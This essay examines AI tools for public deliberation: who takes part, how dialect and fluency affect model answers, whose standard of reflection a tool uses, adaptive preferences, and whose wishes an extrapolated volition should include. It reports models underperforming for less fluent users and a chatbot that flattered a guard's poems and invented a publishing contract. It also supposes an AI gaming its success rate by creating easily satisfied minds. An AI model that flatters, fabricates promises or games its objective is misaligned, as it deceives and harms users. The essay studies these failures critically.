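A retired engineer can spare an evening online much more easily than a nurse who works nights and has two children. The nurse may also be less used to writing out her arguments and less confident that anyone wants to read them. AI can shorten the task and let her do it at any hour, but it puts some people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described the tasks involved in running a public deliberation to 1,850 Germans, varying at random whether a person or an AI system would do each one. Respondents' interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when AI would do the task, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance, so the drop came mostly from sceptics.

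Income and education made no detectable difference to people's interest. But saying you're interested in a survey response takes little effort, and time and money probably matter more when someone has to give up an evening. An AI system might bring in the nurse but put off her neighbour, who distrusts it, so organisers should also offer a way to take part without AI.

People who do take part have to put their views into words, often in a second language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that people used a major free chatbot disproportionately in English, particularly in countries where models perform poorly in the main language. So the help they get depends partly on how well they write English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese speakers' real writing requests into English at different levels of fluency,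 then gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 models. The models answered poorly organised requests with weaker writing, though they didn't copy spelling mistakes. A request that scored one point higher on any one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

The effect is small, and simulated mistakes may differ from real ones. But someone who struggles with vocabulary often struggles with organisation too, so the losses can add up. They also affect people who may be using AI because they find it hard to express themselves.

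Some training methods seem to favour higher-status ways of writing. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that models answer nearly everyone in Standard English. In all ten model families it examined, training on preferences favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. According to *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), models also imitate richer online communities better than poorer ones, and the result is often a caricature. If a system drafts a statement for a resident and makes her sound like a stereotype, her neighbours may take her less seriously. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models performed worse for users with less education or weaker English, though developers have since replaced those models.

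Even a fluent participant may not get a fair hearing. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) explains the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's distinction between two kinds of exclusion. *External exclusion* keeps people out of the discussion, while *internal exclusion* lets them in but gives their words less weight because they don't speak in the expected way. For example, a consultant who calmly cites pollution figures can seem more reasonable than a mother who cries while describing her son's asthma attack, although she may know more about what the smoke does to a child.

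Young argued that calm speech isn't neutral, because people can use it to disguise their interests. She also thought rules against rhetoric mostly discount less powerful groups, and that rhetoric can help a speaker address what her listeners care about. She wanted discussions to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Monique Deveaux (2016) adds that some cultural minorities and Aboriginal peoples resist having to "translate" their claims into reasons that everyone could accept.

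A story can also mislead, because one asthma attack doesn't show how many children will fall ill. But Young wanted stories to supplement arguments, so listeners can still ask for the figures.

There is some evidence that AI can help people prepare for a discussion without widening the gaps between them. In Li and colleagues' trial, writing alone raised scores mainly among people who were already arguing well, while the AI reflector raised them throughout the range. This is encouraging for the nurse, although the participants were Americans who had signed up for online studies. The scoring system also gives higher marks for explicit justification, so it can't be used to judge whether people who make their points in other ways got a better hearing.

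AI tools that join the discussion have done less to equalise it. Participants in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) often said that AI facilitators made their groups more inclusive, but people's shares of the conversation became no more equal and they took slightly fewer turns. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) likewise found no effect on the balance of participation in two studies, and in one of them people felt they had less opportunity to take part. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) reports that feedback from an AI system probably made speaking time somewhat more equal, but the study included only seven groups.

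More participation may not bring more influence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 Koreans into groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system rephrased the junior's private messages and posted them as its own. These juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors dismissed the messages as a machine's. Juniors felt better when the AI only posted its own counterarguments, which made disagreement seem more normal. Across all conditions, groups chose what the seniors preferred 80 percent of the time.

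### Whose standard of good reflection

Suppose a resident opposes the plants because her grandparents' graves lie beside the proposed site. A reflector could treat this as a value to explore, as a bias towards the familiar, or as irrelevant to a decision about air quality. Learning more about the graves would not show which is correct. Any system that helps people reflect needs some standard for what counts as bias, what is relevant and what is a good reason, even if its designers never write one down.

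To find out whose standards language models absorb, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls in 2023. They found that models trained on human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated people. Developers have long since replaced those models, and the method itself has problems. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Julia Li, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that surveys of models' cultural values can give unstable results and that some apparent leanings came from the design of the test. A claim that a model is "Western" or "left-wing" therefore means little unless the result holds up when researchers reword the questions.

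How models give advice may be more revealing. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared replies from three leading models of late 2025 with people's replies to 1,280 personal problems on Reddit. Another model sorted the replies by the role the adviser took, such as a reassuring "Healer".

| | Share of replies that mainly reassure | Effective number of roles, out of 5 |
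|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 46.2% | 3.87 |
| The three models | 91.3–99.8% | 1.01–1.45 |

Reddit users varied their approach, sometimes challenging the person and sometimes giving practical help, while the models mostly didn't. Reddit users aren't an ideal benchmark, and newer models may behave differently. But a system that nearly always reassures people in difficulty reflects one view of what they need, and many families and cultures would disagree with that view.

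It is much less clear whether using the same systems makes people think alike. In Li and colleagues' trial, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank after discussion by 0.56 points in groups that had used the reflector, 0.45 in those that had done the writing task, and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. As with Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots, people may have learned facts they had lacked, or one system may have pulled them towards its own outlook. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to reflectors with different standards. If each group moved towards its own reflector's standard, shared facts would not explain the change.

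Instead of accepting the developer's standard, users could choose their own, as in Koralus's marketplace of questions, or a citizens' assembly could set one for public decisions. This would take much power away from AI companies. However, people would have to choose a standard before it had helped them reflect. If the public chose, a majority would decide which of a minority's reasons count as good.

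Letting each community write its own standard would help with that. Julia Li cites research in which historically disadvantaged American communities discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules. She also warns that such consultations depend on local organisations that can run them, so the communities with the fewest resources could end up with the systems that suit them least. A public body that relies on community standards would have to pay for these consultations. It should also accept statements that fail the standard, so that the woman with the graves can still have her reason recorded.

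### Preferences shaped by poor options

Some people's wants have adjusted to hard lives, and an outsider may be especially tempted to correct these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting them without choosing to or noticing the change, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less. Such changes are a problem for any method that simply satisfies existing wants, because it would treat keeping the grapes out of the fox's reach as no loss to him.

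The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprivation can lead many people to expect less. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were in poor health. The widows were probably no healthier than the widowers but seem to have expected less. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman who accepted lower pay than men at a brick kiln and apparently did not see this as unjust. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health and control over one's work, whether or not people currently ask for them.

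Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that deprivation can distort what people want but warns against treating deprived people as poor judges of their own lives. For example, a woman may eat less so that her husband's family can eat more. She may have worked out that she will need the family's support and would lose it by demanding an equal share, even if she doesn't think she deserves less. Lecturing her about self-worth would then be insulting and useless, while an income of her own might change her choice immediately. Khader wants outsiders who suspect that a preference is adaptive to investigate it with the person and include her in deciding what to do about it.

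An AI adviser has to distinguish between the same two explanations. If a poor insurance buyer asks for the lowest premium, she may have given up on decent care, or she may know exactly what she can pay in a bad month. The adviser can't tell which from the request alone, but it can ask which plan she would choose if the plans all cost the same, and check whether she qualifies for a subsidy. If a subsidy would let her afford the plan she wants, there was nothing wrong with her preference.

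Advice can also narrow a person's options. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and named a place to sign it. He prepared carefully for the signing, but nobody came. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

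Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In *opting*, a person knowingly makes a life-changing choice that she can't easily undo. In *converting*, someone else pushes her into a new outlook, and in *drifting*, she commits herself by small steps without noticing. Ji argues that AI can make converting and drifting feel like opting. Suppose an assistant ranks training courses for a girl leaving school and puts a short care-work certificate first because people with her grades usually finish it. If her family is well connected, she will compare this with her aunt's advice, but if she has nobody to ask, she may never hear about the nursing degree further down the list, and she may not be able to afford more training if the certificate doesn't help her.

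To prevent this, Ji proposes three duties:

- *Existential honesty*: a system should admit what it can't predict about a life the person hasn't lived, and which values its ranking assumes.
- *Ecological rationality*: its advice should fit her circumstances, including how well she could absorb a mistake.
- *Counterfactual reparation*: companies and institutions should keep records of the advice and help people return to paths it led them away from.

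Ji's argument is philosophical, and the paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens. In the guard's case, a chatbot invented a contract, which is a much cruder failure than a slanted ranking. The paper also doesn't compare AI with having no adviser, which may be the second girl's real alternative. A chatbot that mentions the nursing degree could widen her options considerably. The third duty is the most original, because disadvantaged people often need a second chance more than a better forecast. Fulfilling that duty would also be expensive, and a company would need to know which of many influences had led someone astray.

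### The standing of unexamined views

Many residents will never use the reflector, so the government has to decide what to do with their first answers. It might give more weight to people who have reflected. At the seven-person firm, four employees prefer plan A to plan B and three prefer B to A. Suppose anyone who completes a reflection session gets two votes instead of one. All three supporters of B complete it, but only one supporter of A does, because the other three work nights. B now wins by 6 votes to 5, although nobody has changed their mind.

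The argument for equal votes is that people who must live under a decision are entitled to an equal say in it, and that knowing more or judging better doesn't give anyone authority over the rest. Whoever runs a test for voters can also use it to exclude people. Officials in Southern American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress stepped in during the 1960s. An AI system that certified people as "reflective" would give its controller similar power, and might look more objective.

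But a vote is also a form of power over other people. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated citizens should have extra votes. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to suffer from incompetent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that considers the evidence. In the factory example, the neighbours misjudge a risk that other people also face.

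Brennan is right that ill-informed choices can harm others, but the comparison with juries supports a different remedy. Courts give every juror the evidence and count their votes equally. A government can do the same by putting the main facts on the ballot paper and publishing the results of the reflection sessions before the vote. It can also prevent any majority from imposing some harms. When officials only want advice, they can report people's first and considered answers side by side, with the number of people who gave each.

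Some people will have time to reflect and still refuse. They may find it tiring or consider their reasons private. A religious believer may not want to re-examine her faith for every decision, just as the altruist in Carlsmith's example could reasonably decline to read a novel that tends to turn people into egoists. People can lose things they value by reflecting, and they are entitled to take that into account.

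The claim to be left alone has limits when others will bear the consequences, because whoever makes the choice owes them some attention to the facts. But making a voter explain herself to a machine demands more than asking her to look at a risk figure, and secret ballots have never required anyone to give reasons. People should therefore be able to skip a reflection tool without losing a service or any of the weight of their vote.

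### Who belongs in an extrapolation

A voter who skips the reflector can use it next time, but animals and people who don't exist yet can't, so any reflection on their part has to be hypothetical. The choice of whom to include matters most in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a very powerful AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He would start only from humans alive at the time.

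Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. Including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Animals' extrapolated wishes could also be alarming. And since some people care about animals and others don't, it seems fair for those who care to use some of their own influence to protect them. A small minority with strong feelings might be enough, because few people would gain much from hurting animals.

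Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify the AI's developers in extrapolating only themselves. The argument therefore depends on fairness between people who might otherwise fight over control. Living people can protest or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is an obvious group they could agree on. Yet the proposal also includes infants and tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. That reason also applies to many animals and to any digital minds that people create. A reader commenting on the page lists rival starting points, such as everyone who has ever lived or people weighted by their current influence, and says none is obvious enough to settle the argument.

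Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, present and future:

1. The AI can't decide whose wishes to start from, because it needs an answer before it can extrapolate anything.
2. It would be wrong to extrapolate only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI. They might come to care equally about everyone else, but they might not.
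3. Animals and digital minds would be in the same position if the AI extrapolated only humans.
4. Humans are even less likely to care enough about them, as factory farming suggests.
5. The harm could be enormous, because digital minds may be cheap to copy and people may spread wild animals to other planets.
6. So the AI should include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

Future beings need a special rule, because an AI that tried to satisfy whoever existed after it acted could raise its success rate by creating minds that are easy to satisfy. If it could satisfy only five of ten people, it would succeed for 50 percent. If it first created 90 minds that wanted only a blue light, it would succeed for 95 percent without helping any more of the original ten. Moret's AI would instead act on the wishes of those who exist now, then include new beings once they come into existence.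 He expects the existing members to foresee this problem and refuse to create such minds. That works if they all dislike the result, but a faction might want to create a billion minds that share its aims.

Bad wishes also create a problem for proposals that include only humans. Thomas Cederborg raised one example, which Yudkowsky accepted in 2023. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. If 99 percent would create a world worth 1 to everyone and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, to an ordinary person. She would do better to give the 1 percent everything in return for being left unharmed. The rule for combining wishes therefore matters as much as whose wishes are included. Arbital also suggests letting the project's contributors, once extrapolated, veto a terrible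 result, but this gives a small group the privilege the proposal was meant to avoid.

Moret's analogy makes a strong case that animals' interests should not depend entirely on human goodwill, but it is less convincing about their wishes. A squirrel that understood economics would have little in common with an ordinary squirrel, which is an extreme form of Rosati's worry about idealised selves. The AI could count a squirrel's interest in not suffering without asking what the squirrel would want if it were much more intelligent. That would address the harm Moret fears most while leaving out the part of his proposal that nobody knows how to interpret.

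Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to carry out his version. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. Pushing for the plan could also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off than under the original proposal.

Developers already make a version of this choice. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that a company takes an ethical position by default if it trains a model to avoid racism but not to consider animal suffering. A government does the same if it lists only residents as stakeholders when it sites a power plant. It could appoint a person to argue for the wildlife and for people who will live there in fifty years. Unlike an extrapolated volition, that person would have to answer questions about what she claimed and why.
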